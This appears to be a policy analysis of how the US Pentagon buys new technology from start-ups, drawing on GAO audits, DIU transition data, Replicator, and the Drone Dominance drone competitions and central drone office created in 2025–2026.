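The best-known example is Anduril, which won an open award in 2019 and at least $756 million in military contracts through 2023. Another is Aevum, which designs drone-launched rockets. It received a $4.9 million launch contract two months after its $50,000 award, so the two sides had probably been talking already. Neither case shows what would have happened without the award.

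The awards look like a cheap way to find suppliers. If an open award raises a firm's chance of a contract by 11.4 points, the Air Force spends about $440,000, or about nine awards, for each extra firm that gets a contract. Across the range of 2 to 21 points, that cost falls from about $2.6 million to about $240,000. These figures exclude Phase 2 money and the cost of running the competitions.

The Phase 2 result is less encouraging for a firm in the valley of death. Howell and colleagues found no effect from winning one of these larger awards, which pay for prototypes. They suggest that the prospect of Phase 2 money may be part of why a Phase 1 award attracts investors. Fewer firms compete for Phase 2, so the study may have missed a modest gain, but it gives no sign that paying for a prototype brings a production order closer. It did not examine whether procurement money was available.

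Comparing winners with losers also can't show whether the reform increased the total amount of new technology the Pentagon bought. If the money for new suppliers was fixed, some winners may have taken contracts that would otherwise have gone to losers. They may have taken venture investment from losers too, since venture funds also have limited money. Doubling the number of awards might therefore produce much less than double the benefit, especially if investors stopped seeing an award as a distinction.

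An open call is most useful when officials don't know what firms can offer. An army that has already decided to buy 10,000 small attack drones knows roughly what it wants, and it needs the drones to work together. Howell and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that open calls suit modular products in wide use, and they found a larger effect among firms outside aerospace and defence. Drones partly fit this description because many of their components have civilian uses. But the open topics asked for technology with both military and civilian uses, and an attack drone has no civilian buyers. The results should therefore apply better to navigation software that could also steer a delivery drone than to a munition that only a ministry can buy.

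## What auditors found between prototype and production

The Air Force study counted any later contract as a success, so it can't show what happens to a prototype that works but has no buyer. GAO auditors can look more closely because they read internal plans and agreements that the public databases leave out, and they question the officials who wrote them. But GAO takes many of its figures from the agencies it audits, and its reports often describe the Pentagon as it was a year or more earlier.

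### How DIU buys a prototype

The Pentagon created the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), headquartered in Silicon Valley, in 2015 to bring commercial technology into the military quickly. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) describes the buying method that DIU introduced in 2016.

A service or command brings DIU a problem, and DIU checks whether companies already sell something that might solve it. It then publishes a short statement of the problem, without a detailed specification. Firms have about ten days to answer with a paper of up to five pages or up to fifteen slides. DIU invites the more promising firms to pitch, asks the best of them for full proposals and negotiates terms. The winners sign other transaction agreements (OTAs) and typically have 12 to 24 months to build and test a prototype. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon may order production from the same firm without a new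 competition, as long as firms competed for the prototype.

The Defense Innovation Unit's (DIU) process resembles the Air Force's open topics, except that a military customer has asked for help before any firm applies. DIU can also change the number of awards during a project. For a project on resilient satellite communications, it received 132 proposals, initially had money for eight agreements, and had signed nine by September 2023.

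DIU signs the agreements for its prototypes, but its partners in the services and commands provided more than 90 percent of the money. Its record is therefore a fair test of how much a central office can achieve by signing quickly when others control the budget.

### Fourteen percent or fifty-one percent

From fiscal years 2016 to 2023, DIU made 450 prototype awards, obligating about $1.7 billion. Sixty-two of them (14 percent) led to a production contract or a similar follow-on. DIU reports a rate of 51 percent because it counts only projects in which at least one firm has finished its prototype. If 62 is 51 percent of those projects, there were about 120 of them.

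The 62 agreements probably came from slightly fewer projects, because one project can produce several. The Defense Innovation Unit's *FY 2023 Annual Report* lists ten follow-ons for that year, including two drones from one project and two cybersecurity products from another.

A new firm's chance of a production order lies between these two percentages. The 14 percent is too low because it includes firms that were still building their prototypes. DIU made 171 of the 450 awards in the last two years of the period. If none of those had yet led to a follow-on, the rate among the older awards was 62 in 279, or 22 percent. The 51 percent is too high because a project counts as a success when any one of its firms gets a contract. For example, two firms built small underwater vehicles for the Navy, and by the end of 2023 only one had an order.

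Firms also face hurdles before a prototype award and after a follow-on. Kapstein, Ospital and Wolff (2026) calculated in *Defence innovation and procurement reform* that about 6 percent of the proposals sent to the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) won a prototype award. DIU's *DIU FY22 Transitions* (2023) reports that only 16 of the first 52 follow-ons became part of a programme of record.

| Starting point | Result | Share |
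|---|---|---|
| Proposals since 2016 | Prototype award | about 6% |
| Prototype awards, 2016–2023 | Follow-on contract | 14% (62 of 450) |
| Firms with a prototype award | Follow-on contract | 15% (57 of 389) |
| Awards made before fiscal 2022 | Follow-on contract | at most 22% (62 of 279) |
| Projects with a finished prototype | Follow-on for at least one firm | 51% |
| Prototype awards, 2016–2022 | Programme of record | about 4% (16 of roughly 360) |

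Even a follow-on contract may bring no orders, because DIU counts framework contracts and listings in a federal catalogue from which agencies need not buy. The $5.5 billion it reports as the value of its follow-ons is the sum of their ceilings. The average ceiling is also a poor guide for drone makers, because ceilings vary widely by field. By the end of fiscal year 2022, thirteen autonomy products had follow-ons with a combined ceiling of $354 million, or about $27 million each, while nine space products averaged about $233 million.

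A 2023 Navy contract for a small underwater vehicle was worth up to $350 million, according to Defense News' *Pentagon technology hub sees lower transition rate, higher value deals* (2024). That is nearly the combined ceiling of all thirteen earlier autonomy follow-on contracts. Huntington Ingalls, which builds the Navy's aircraft carriers, won it. The Defense Innovation Unit's figures cover commercial technology, and some of the money goes to existing suppliers. Only 38 percent of the firms with prototype awards were selling to the Pentagon for the first time.

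Kapstein and colleagues checked DIU's record without relying on its own count of successes. DIU lists products from successful prototypes in a catalogue for other Pentagon buyers. The researchers compared the listed firms with Pentagon suppliers of similar location, sector, size, age and patenting, and followed both groups' contracts from 2017 to 2025. Before the listing, the two groups were equally likely to win a contract. Afterwards, the listed firms won contracts more often than the others, and their contracts were larger.

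This evidence is probably weaker than the Air Force study's because Kapstein and colleagues, who call it strong causal evidence, could not match firms on product quality. A firm gets into the catalogue by building a product that works, which it might have sold anyway. Anduril has had products in the catalogue since 2021 and sold $300 million worth to the Pentagon in 2025, but few people would credit the catalogue with most of that.

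### Slow awards and missing budgets

DIU aims to sign a prototype agreement within 60 to 90 days of receiving a proposal. In fiscal year 2023 it took 197 days on average, according to Edwards (2024). GAO calculated from DIU's award data that 85 percent of the awards since 2016 had taken longer than 90 days, with an average of about 172 days. DIU officials told the auditors that they were keeping the target as an ideal and did not expect to reach it soon.

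It is less clear whether DIU has been getting slower. Edwards (2022), in *DIU Reports 31% Rise in Awarded Prototype Other Transaction Contracts*, gave an average of 137 days for fiscal year 2021. ExecutiveGov gave 142 business days for 2022, or about 199 calendar days. If the 2023 figure of 197 days is in calendar days, the average barely changed between 2022 and 2023.

Six or seven months is quick for the Pentagon, and close to what the illustrative start-up with 20 months of cash had allowed for. The harder wait comes after the prototype. Both underwater vehicles were finished in 2019, but the Navy didn't sign its production contract until 2023. Most start-ups can't wait four years for an order, as a shipbuilder can.

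DIU officials told GAO that some working prototypes fail to reach production because the office that wanted them can't find long-term funding. Two other projects suggest that it helps to arrange the funding first. DIU took on a targeting software project because its military partner had already included money to buy the software in its future budgets. The firm finished the prototype in 2023, and DIU reported a production agreement in November 2024. For a project on cyber threats, US Cyber Command was ready to pay for both the prototypes and production, and three of the four firms had production awards about a year and a half after the last prototype ended. GAO examined only six projects and deliberately picked large ones, so these cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

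Congress has since raised DIU's own research funding from $185 million in fiscal year 2023 to $983 million in 2024, including $589 million to help get products into use. GAO's figures stop in September 2023, so they can't show whether the money helped.

A separate Pentagon fund, APFIT, pays $10 million to $50 million per project for first production runs. Its total awards passed $2 billion in July 2026, according to MeriTalk. Teleidoscope, an early recipient, had built a camera system for the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) to watch the airspace around Washington. DIU says a $16.8 million award from the fund brought the system into service several years sooner. That is DIU's own estimate, but it fits the rest of the evidence, since the firm had a working product and a customer and needed procurement money.

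West (2026), who directs DIU, told Congress in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* that new products often get stuck after the contract, while firms seek permission to connect to military networks, access to classified systems, or time on a test range. He described combat power in the hands of troops as "the only measure of transition that matters". By that standard DIU's published record is incomplete, because listing a product in a catalogue doesn't mean that troops have it.

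GAO also asked for better performance measures. Three of the five performance goals that DIU had before August 2023 lacked a numerical target, including the goal of getting products to the forces. GAO made six recommendations, and DIU accepted all six. GAO still listed them all as open in August 2026, though DIU had said it would include targets in its assessment for fiscal year 2026.

### $16 billion for prototypes, $2 billion for production

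DIU accounts for a small part of the Pentagon's prototype spending. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (September 2025) covers these agreements across the whole department. OTA obligations rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, of which about $16 billion went to prototypes and $2 billion to production.

The one-in-eight ratio between the two figures doesn't measure the share of prototype spending that leads to production, because this year's production money mostly pays for systems prototyped in earlier years, and some "prototypes" are the finished product. The Pentagon's Space Development Agency, for instance, plans to put more than 100 satellites into service under prototype agreements.

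The larger difficulty is that the Pentagon cannot reliably track production that follows under a standard contract. Once a year it asks contracting staff to report these contracts by hand. For fiscal year 2023 they reported 48, the figure the Pentagon gave Congress. GAO checked the entries and found that only seven were standard production contracts, while most of the others were OTAs. Officials said they had left a field out of the form. As a result, nobody, including GAO, knows how many prototypes lead to production.

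The Pentagon also doesn't know how much of the money reaches new firms. From 2021 to 2024, 94 percent of OTA money went to agreements with "significant" participation by non-traditional suppliers, meaning companies that don't usually sell to the Pentagon. But one small firm supplying an important part for a prime contractor's missile can qualify the whole agreement. The two non-traditional suppliers that received the most were Microsoft and AstraZeneca. About half of the prototype money went through consortia, groups of companies with a manager who distributes the work, and the federal database often names only the manager.

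GAO then followed 18 weapon projects that had used prototype OTAs. Ten had returned, or planned to return, to standard contracts for further development and then production. Two planned to use the right to order production without a new competition, two would deliver everything under prototype agreements, and four had not decided.

Officials had reasons for going back to standard contracts, which let the government see a supplier's costs and end the contract on its own authority. Some OTAs let the supplier walk away too. Some Army officials wanted to use OTAs for production, but their leaders told them the projects were too expensive for that. Others said their technology needed more development before production. One Pentagon agency turned down requests for production OTAs because it lacked staff experienced in writing them.

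Moving to a standard contract for production can be awkward for a young company, which may lack the accounting system the contract requires. In one Army project, the prime contractor bought the newcomer and took over its cost reporting. In another, the prime helped its new suppliers comply, which added two or three months. Officials told GAO that these problems were minor. They may be right, but GAO did not ask the firms that had dropped out.

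These 18 projects were satellites, air defences and long-range missiles, and primes led most of them, so the ten-in-18 figure shouldn't be applied to small drones. Officials thought production OTAs worked best for commercial products and non-traditional firms, a description that fits a start-up's drone fairly well. They also warned that a well-written OTA can't make up for bad planning. The Army used an OTA for a new self-propelled howitzer but had to cancel the project because the gun could not withstand repeated firing.

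### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, tried to overcome these delays by announcing Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025. The systems would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. Hicks wanted them to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. Officials also hoped to develop a process that the services could reuse for other purchases.

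A group of senior officials under Hicks ran Replicator, with DIU as its secretariat. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the Pentagon asked to move $300 million of fiscal year 2023 funds from other uses. Congress provided another $200 million for 2024, but did not finish that year's defence budget until March, when seven of Replicator's 24 months had gone. The Pentagon requested a further $500 million for fiscal year 2025.

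The Pentagon has kept most of its Replicator purchases secret. Officials have confirmed the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition from the established drone maker AeroVironment, two types of drone from Anduril, and one from Performance Drone Works. Anduril's Dive-LD underwater vehicle was reportedly also on the list. Seven companies supplied software to control the systems and let them work together. The Army's head of acquisition, Doug Bush, called his service the "biggest player" in the first batch (Albon, 2024, *First round of Replicator to heavily feature Army systems, Bush says*). By August 2024 the Pentagon had contracts for 30 hardware and software efforts, with more than 50 major subcontracts (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon begins awarding contracts for next round of Replicator*).

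Only hundreds of Replicator systems had arrived by the deadline, instead of thousands, according to one former defence official cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon's secrecy makes this hard to check. Its inspector general announced a review of Replicator in July 2024, and the conclusions might settle the matter.

No public audit explains the shortfall, so the causes are partly guesswork. For small drones, the total budget was probably not the main cause. At the price of the Marine Corps' Bolt-M, a little under $40,000, the first $500 million would have bought about 12,500 munitions. Even at $150,000 each, it would have bought more than 3,000. But boats and underwater vehicles cost far more, and nobody outside the Pentagon knows how the money was divided.

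A shortage of time looks like a better explanation. GAO reports that DIU asked companies for small uncrewed boats in January 2024 and had signed agreements by August. That left a year until the deadline, and a DIU prototype normally takes one to two years before production starts. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, had warned Congress in October 2023 that the acquisition system could not meet Replicator's schedule except in a few cases outside the normal budget rules. Some companies also called the Pentagon's approach "very disorganized and confusing".

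Replicator gives some support to both sides of the argument about centralisation. A senior official with a deadline got contracts signed for 30 efforts in a year, and at least two of the suppliers were young firms. But she still had to ask Congress for money in the usual way, and a central order could not provide factories that no one had funded.

The programme changed direction in September 2024, when Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, announced that its second phase, Replicator 2, would buy defences against small drones. Albon (2024) reported in *Small-drone defense is next in Pentagon's Replicator buying push* that the Pentagon planned to request money for it in the budget for fiscal year 2026. That meant waiting until at least October 2025. In January 2025, days before the change of administration, Robertson (2025) doubted in *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain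 future* that the programme would last.

In August 2025 the new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved Replicator 2 into a new counter-drone organisation, Joint Interagency Task Force 401. The task force announced its first purchase on 11 January 2026, more than 15 months after Austin's decision.

It is less clear what happened to the original effort, and the Congressional Research Service names no new owner for it. Its successor may be a Defense Autonomous Working Group that West mentioned in his testimony. In 2025 the working group joined DIU and the Navy in offering a $100 million prize for software that can direct groups of autonomous systems, much like the software in Replicator's second batch.

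### The Navy's robots and ships

The Navy had wanted uncrewed boats and submarines since before Replicator began, and it had trouble for a different reason. For GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), auditors interviewed more than 200 officials and visited the squadrons and centres that develop and test the vehicles. They found that separate parts of the Navy, each responsible for one kind of vessel or aircraft, wrote the requirements and competed for funding. Robots had to compete with submarines and aircraft carriers, and little money was left for them.

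Senior leaders had recognised the problem for more than a decade, but they changed jobs often. In 2021 the Navy published a plan to organise the work by what the robots should do instead of by vessel type, but it had not carried out the plan as of March 2025. The Navy fixed detailed requirements at the start for its two largest uncrewed vessels, one on the surface and one underwater. GAO thinks this leads to long delays and to vehicles that are out of date when they arrive.

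The Navy had several offices, and each had a large, expensive programme to protect, which suggests that spreading authority among offices will not by itself help newcomers. GAO wanted more central control of the budget, with all the Navy's robots managed as one portfolio and money that managers could move between projects. It also wanted the Navy to let requirements change as the vehicles improved.

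The Navy report describes an organisation that has since changed, though. GAO relied on secret records, so the original, finished in March 2025, was classified, and the public version did not come out until June 2026. In between, the Navy put its robot purchases under a single portfolio acquisition executive. GAO has not yet assessed the new arrangement.

### Immature technology and missing staff

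GAO's annual review of major weapons, published in July 2026, gives some evidence that projects also wait because they aren't ready. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that joined the Pentagon's five-year middle-tier acquisition route between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology. Some finished with nothing the forces could use. These programmes are very expensive and mostly not the work of start-ups, but start-ups' projects may be delayed for the same reason. A small firm whose autonomy software still fails under jamming probably shouldn't get a production order, and won't get one just because the buying office works faster.

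The review also found that the Pentagon has lost many of the people who do the buying. In response to GAO's questionnaires, 40 of the 48 programme offices it studied in detail reported trouble with staffing, and 37 had lost staff. The biggest reform behind this was a scheme that paid federal employees to resign. Between January and June 2025, the Pentagon approved more than 48,000 resignations under the scheme, equal to 6.3 percent of its workforce. A hiring freeze then made it hard to replace the people who left.

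One office lost 38 percent of its core staff in a year and replaced only a third of them, leaving it about a quarter smaller. Another said it takes eight months to a year to hire someone from outside government, get them a security clearance and teach them enough to be useful.

Staff losses like these could hurt new firms more than primes. OTAs have few standard terms, so they depend on officials with the experience to write their own, and the Pentagon was already short of such people. An overworked official is also more likely to extend an existing contract than to learn about a company nobody in the office has dealt with. This is only a prediction, and GAO says it can't yet tell what the full effects will be. The evidence also comes from programme offices' own accounts, and an office that is running late has an obvious reason to blame a staff shortage. Twelve offices reported heavier workloads,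 and seven reported losing knowledge they needed. In one office that lost seven civilian posts, the remaining staff have been working weekends, which officials there say has so far prevented delays.

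## The Pentagon's central drone office and its bulk orders

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had already begun to change the buying system that GAO's auditors described. In July 2025 he told field commanders to get their own small drones. By the following spring the Pentagon was ordering them centrally, in bulk, after public competitions, and in June 2026 Hegseth put nearly all its drone programmes under one office. It is too early to judge these reforms as a whole, but the Pentagon publishes the orders and deliveries from its competitions, so outsiders can check some of the promises.

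### New rules in 2025

Hegseth's July 2025 order aimed to field small drones widely by the end of 2026. He directed colonels and Navy captains to enable the buying, testing and training, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Directs Widespread Use Of Expendable Drones By End Of 2026*. Under the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), each service had to plan and pay for testing and training, and to exempt most small drones from its flight-safety rules. Colonels and captains therefore had permission to buy drones but still depended on their service for much of the money.

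In November 2025 Hegseth announced the Acquisition Transformation Strategy, which covers weapons of all kinds. The strategy gives the new portfolio acquisition executives more freedom to accept a less capable product if it arrives sooner. Buyers must also look first for products that companies already sell, and should keep two suppliers for critical parts into early production.

The defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law that December, gave the portfolio executives a legal basis. Congress also raised the contract value above which a supplier must certify its costs from $2.5 million to $10 million, and excused many companies new to defence from some accounting requirements. These changes should help start-ups more than prime contractors, which already have accountants to handle such requirements. Neither the strategy nor the act changed when Congress approves the money.

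### How the drone competitions work

The first large test of these ideas is the Drone Dominance Program, a programme to buy small one-way attack drones. Officials say on its website that it follows Hegseth's strategy by combining steady demand with a competition that draws on private capital. Hegseth's launch plan was to spend $1 billion from the 2025 tax and spending law on about 340,000 drones over two years, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. That is about $2,900 each. Officials now plan to spend $1.1 billion on over 200,000, or up to $5,500 each. The cost of warheads may explain part of the difference.

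Because Congress had already voted the money outside the annual budget, the programme did not have to wait for the two-year planning cycle.

The Pentagon planned four rounds, about six months apart. S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), issued by a Navy contracting office, sets the rules for the second. Firms had to apply by 8 May with proof of recent production and a list of where their parts came from. Officials checked applications against fixed conditions rather than scoring them. Accepted firms were due at a camp in Michigan in June, at their own expense, with at least 20 drones that they would not get back. A long-range drone had to fly at least 10 kilometres. A close-quarters drone had to enter a building through a window and reach the next room despite radio interference.

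About ten firms in each category would then receive a paid order for 120 drones. Any firm that failed to deliver all of them by two weeks before the final would lose its place and its payment. Defence ministries don't often test whether a company can manufacture before giving it a large order.

In the final, which the Pentagon calls a Gauntlet, the makers train troops for about three days, and the troops then fly the drones. The makers do not know the full scenarios in advance. Officials assess how well the drones perform, what the troops think of them, and how sound each maker's factory and supply chain are. They publish the ranking but not the formula used to produce it.

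The five best firms in each category are due orders of 8,000, 7,000, 6,000, 5,000 and 4,000 drones. Prices are fixed at $4,500 for a long-range drone, $3,500 for a close-quarters one and $3,250 for each munition, and at least 60 percent of the drones must come with a munition. At that minimum, the largest long-range order is worth about $51.6 million and the smallest close-quarters order about $21.8 million.

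The Pentagon calls this an "advanced market commitment" because it announces prices and quantities before firms invest. That removes part of the hold-up problem, but the Pentagon pays only on delivery and, unlike in Carril's proposal, does not help fund the factory.

Half of each order is due within two and a half months and the rest within five. If a delivery is late, the Pentagon cuts the payment by 20 percent, and after eight months it may cancel the rest of the order. A firm with a 20 percent margin would make no profit on a late delivery.

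Even an order for 8,000 drones is legally a prototype contract, although a production contract can follow without another competition. A start-up can therefore have enough orders to fill its factory but no funding in the regular budget.

### Round one ran late

Round one was quick by Pentagon standards. Officials published the request on 17 December 2025, chose 25 firms from hundreds of submissions, and had results by early March, less than three months later. DIU, which runs the programme, had been taking six or seven months to sign a prototype agreement. Travis Metz, who leads the programme, said the pace felt "insanely slow" to entrepreneurs but "recklessly fast" for the Pentagon, according to Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*.

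Eleven of the 25 won places. Skycutter, a British company, came first with a drone it had developed with the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall and redesigned to remove Chinese parts, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). Neros, a two-year-old start-up founded by former drone racers, came second. DefenseScoop (2026) lists Performance Drone Works among the firms that missed out, although it had already supplied the Pentagon's Replicator programme.

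It is less clear how many drones the Pentagon ordered. Officials planned about $150 million of orders for 30,000 drones, and in June the Department of War quoted Metz as saying that it had ordered them all. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the programme's tracker showed 20,000 at about that time. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reported that the tracker showed 22,320 on 25 August. The Pentagon may have held back the rest for firms that delivered early. In August it gave Neros a bonus order for 2,000 more.

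Deliveries were late too. The firms had two and a half months to deliver half the drones and four and a half months to deliver them all. More than five months after the competition, they had delivered 13,440 drones, 60 percent of the total. Three of the eleven firms had finished: Neros, Griffon Aerospace, and the American arm of a Ukrainian manufacturer, Ukrainian Defense Drones (UDD). Most of the others had delivered about half. The tracker also listed every drone from UDD, Skycutter and ModalAI as awaiting inspection, so fewer than 13,440 were ready for troops.

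Roblin thinks a shortage of parts is the likely cause of the delays. American law keeps Chinese components out of these drones, and American and European factories make too few motors, batteries, sensors and chips to replace them. This is an inference, but it would explain why most of the firms were late at once. The three that finished also had unusual experience. Neros had specialised in mass production early, Griffon is an established maker of target drones, and UDD has a Ukrainian parent that builds drones in quantity. The tracker's data don't show whether the other firms were late because they lacked parts or because they lacked experience.

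The programme's designers knew that parts were in short supply and hoped that large orders would encourage companies to make them. That will take time, and the second round adds a ban on Chinese batteries and motors. A faster buying office can't do much about the shortage, although it could ask for drone makers to get priority when parts are scarce.

Neros, the best performer in round one, had other customers and so did not depend on a single central buyer. It sold drones to the Army, and the Marine Corps paid $17 million for about 8,000, or roughly $2,125 each, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. The central programme's prices are higher but also cover ground equipment and training, so the two are only loosely comparable.

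### Round two gave losers another chance

In the second final, at Fort Carson in Colorado, troops flew 23 drones from 19 companies on 1,858 flights, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. All 11 long-range drones reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 percent of drones in round one had reached 10. The drones had probably improved, but officials had also excluded weaker ones by requiring a 10-kilometre flight at the June qualifier.

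Perennial Autonomy won the long-range category, ahead of Hyperscale, Neros, Skycutter and Swarm Defense Technologies. Neros won the close-quarters category, ahead of ORQA US, XTEND Reality, Vector and ModalAI. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from these nine firms. If it keeps to the published quantities, Neros could receive orders for 14,000 drones, worth $55 million excluding munitions.

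Swarm, XTEND and Vector won no orders in round one but had another chance within six months. This is good evidence that a central buyer can keep a market open if it buys often.

Frequent competitions also make demand less steady for the winners. Griffon and UDD, two of the three firms that had finished their first orders by late August, won nothing in round two. Perennial, which came first at long range in round two, had no recorded deliveries from round one, where it had replaced another firm, though it had supplied other drones directly to military units. A firm that expanded its factory for round one and delivered in full could still be without work by the autumn.

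A firm might wait to build the illustrative $8 million factory until it had won an order. Five of the 11 long-range drones won orders, so the chance of winning was about 45 percent. The average order was to be 6,000 drones, worth about $38.7 million with the minimum number of munitions. At a 20 percent margin, the expected return before the final was about $3.5 million, less than half the cost of the factory. A firm that expected orders only from this round would therefore wait for the result, and then have two and a half months to deliver thousands of drones. Firms that build early must expect to win later rounds too, or have other customers.

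If the Pentagon placed the round-two orders in late September, as planned, the first half is due around mid-December 2026. The Pentagon has already closed applications for round three, which has a separate path for round-two winners, according to NSTXL's *Drone Dominance*. FLYING's *25 Manufacturers to Compete in Pentagon’s $150M Drone Dominance ‘Gauntlet’* reports that later rounds could bring orders for up to 150,000 drones from fewer firms, at as little as $2,300 each. The last round should take place around autumn 2027, and West (2026) told the Senate that the Pentagon intends to buy the 200,000 drones by January 2028. He also said most of the winners were new to defence.

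### One office for drones

On 29 June 2026 Hegseth created an office, abbreviated DRPM-UxS, to run the development, purchase and support of uncrewed systems for all the services (Department of War, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, 2026). Its director reports to Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary.

The office's director chooses which contracting offices will handle drone purchases, can order them to put this work first and can act as their top buying official. He also decides when a programme may move to its next stage, a decision the services often made before.

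The director's powers over money are nearly as wide. He can direct changes to the services' budget requests for drones and order funds moved between drone programmes during the year. If a service objects, Feinberg decides. But the director must still follow the usual rules for moving money, so he cannot overrule Congress.

He decides when a drone is ready for mass production and can stop any system in his portfolio from reaching the forces. He also sets safety and technical standards and controls the online marketplaces where units buy drones. New marketplaces need his approval. The office is exempt from the Pentagon's hiring freezes and staff cuts, an advantage over the programme offices that told GAO they were short of people.

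The office's portfolio includes flying drones of up to about 600 kilograms, most uncrewed boats, ground robots, autonomy software and defences against drones. The office took over Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the counter-drone organisation, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which grew out of Replicator. The services keep the major programmes, including the Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft and the Navy's MQ-25 tanker, according to Scanlon (2026), *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*. The Navy also keeps its medium uncrewed ship.

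The reform centralises control of requirements and budgets more than the authority to sign contracts. Many contracting offices will still sign contracts, but one person can tell them which to prioritise.

The office started slowly. It had no director in early August, and by October Owen West had taken leave from DIU to run it. He had 90 days from his appointment to list the programmes under his control and 120 to produce a plan for carrying out the main changes. If he started around 1 October, the list is due at the end of December, so it is still unsettled exactly which programmes the office controls.

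### Whether centralising helps

The services' own record is the best argument for the office. When the Navy created a similar post for its robots in August, it blamed slow delivery on years of "fragmented requirements, resourcing, and acquisition practices" (U.S. Navy, *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager*, 2026). GAO had reached much the same conclusion about Navy robots that had to compete with submarines for money. A director who can change the services' budget requests can protect drones from that competition.

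A start-up might also have fewer offices to approach, since DIU is now the main point of contact for companies in the portfolio. Common standards would let a small firm's software work with another company's drone. In June the Pentagon's inspector general redirected a review of the counter-drone task force towards whether counter-drone systems work together, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). The findings should show how serious a problem incompatibility is.

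According to a congressional aide cited in Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar*, one side of a long-running argument in the Pentagon wants central control only while the technology is young, with the services taking the work back later. The Senate Armed Services Committee had meanwhile proposed that the Pentagon consider a combatant command for robots, a headquarters on the level of those that run American operations in each region. The Air & Space Forces Association, a group that supports the Air Force, objected that this "would greatly complicate the development, acquisition and operational use" of uncrewed systems. The association has an obvious interest in the Air Force's independence, and its letter was about the command, but the objection also applies to the central drone office.

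The larger risk for new firms is losing the option of a second buyer. Neros could sell to the Army and the Marine Corps while it competed for central orders. Under the memo, the director makes programme decisions that the services must follow, controls every marketplace and can block any system in the portfolio. A firm that he turns down may have no other buyer. If his office chooses a poor design or sets the wrong standard, the mistake affects every service at once.

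The office hasn't replaced the services' own arrangements either. In August the Navy set up its post to work alongside the office, and on 2 October the Army was creating its own autonomy command, Demarest (2026) reported in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*. A company may now have to persuade both the central office and the service.

### Promised, ordered, obligated and delivered

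The gap between an announcement and a delivery is easiest to see with the purchases side by side.

| Purchase | Promised | Ordered | Obligated | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drones, round one | 30,000 | 22,320 by 25 August | no figure | 13,440 by 25 August |
| Attack drones, round two | about 60,000 | planned for September | no figure | no figure |
| Attack drones, rounds three and four | at least 110,000 | none yet | none yet | none yet |
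| Ten counter-drone framework contracts | up to $4.15 billion | no figure | $50 million by 29 September | no figure |
| Equipment for Central Command, 2026 | no figure | about $782 million | no figure | over 25,000 items |
| Autonomous drones, fiscal 2027 budget | $53.6 billion requested | none yet | none yet | none yet |

The $1.1 billion is meant to cover all four rounds of attack drones. The 13,440 drones that had arrived by late August were about 7 percent of the 200,000.

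The gap between contract ceilings and money obligated is widest for counter-drone systems. At the end of September, Task Force 401 and the Army awarded framework contracts to ten companies, with ceilings of $150 million to $500 million each (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards*). Of the combined $4.15 billion ceiling, the Pentagon had obligated $50 million, or 1.2 percent, an average of $5 million a company. The suppliers include the prime contractor L3Harris and younger firms such as Allen Control Systems.

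The figure dates from the day after the awards, so it is not surprising that it was low, and the services, other agencies and allies can order under the same contracts later. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who heads the task force, said a large framework contract would let companies raise capital because they could reasonably expect more business. That would be true only if investors trust a contract's ceiling as a guide to future orders.

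The rest of the money depends on Congress. The Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for autonomous drones in fiscal 2027. Inside Unmanned Systems puts the total request at roughly $74 billion, which matches that sum plus $20.6 billion for defences against drones. The total is about three times what Congress approved for fiscal 2026. The 2026 budget for counter-drone work was about $3.9 billion, less than the ceilings of the ten new contracts.

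Congress had not passed a fiscal 2027 budget when the year began on 1 October, so it extended the previous year's funding levels until mid-December. It does not appear to have passed a full-year budget since, so the $53.6 billion is still a request. If Congress settles on a smaller increase, the Pentagon may have signed framework contracts that it can't use much.

The illustrative start-up that spends $1.5 million a month uses up about $3.8 million of its cash during a stopgap budget from October to mid-December. It can then lose more time while officials turn the new budget into orders. A prime contractor whose existing programmes continue at last year's rate loses much less.

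The attack-drone programme has largely avoided this delay because it already had money from the 2025 tax law, and it ordered more than 20,000 drones within months of its competition. That year the Pentagon also had a central programme for counter-drone equipment, which has bigger contracts but is waiting for Congress. The comparison is imperfect because the programmes buy related but different products and the counter-drone contracts are newer. Still, it suggests that having the money ready mattered more than which office was in charge.

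The office cites the equipment it sent to Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, as evidence of its success. In November the Pentagon announced that the office had delivered more than 25,000 systems there during 2026, for about $782 million, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). More than 24,000 were counter-drone systems, and the rest were over 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles.

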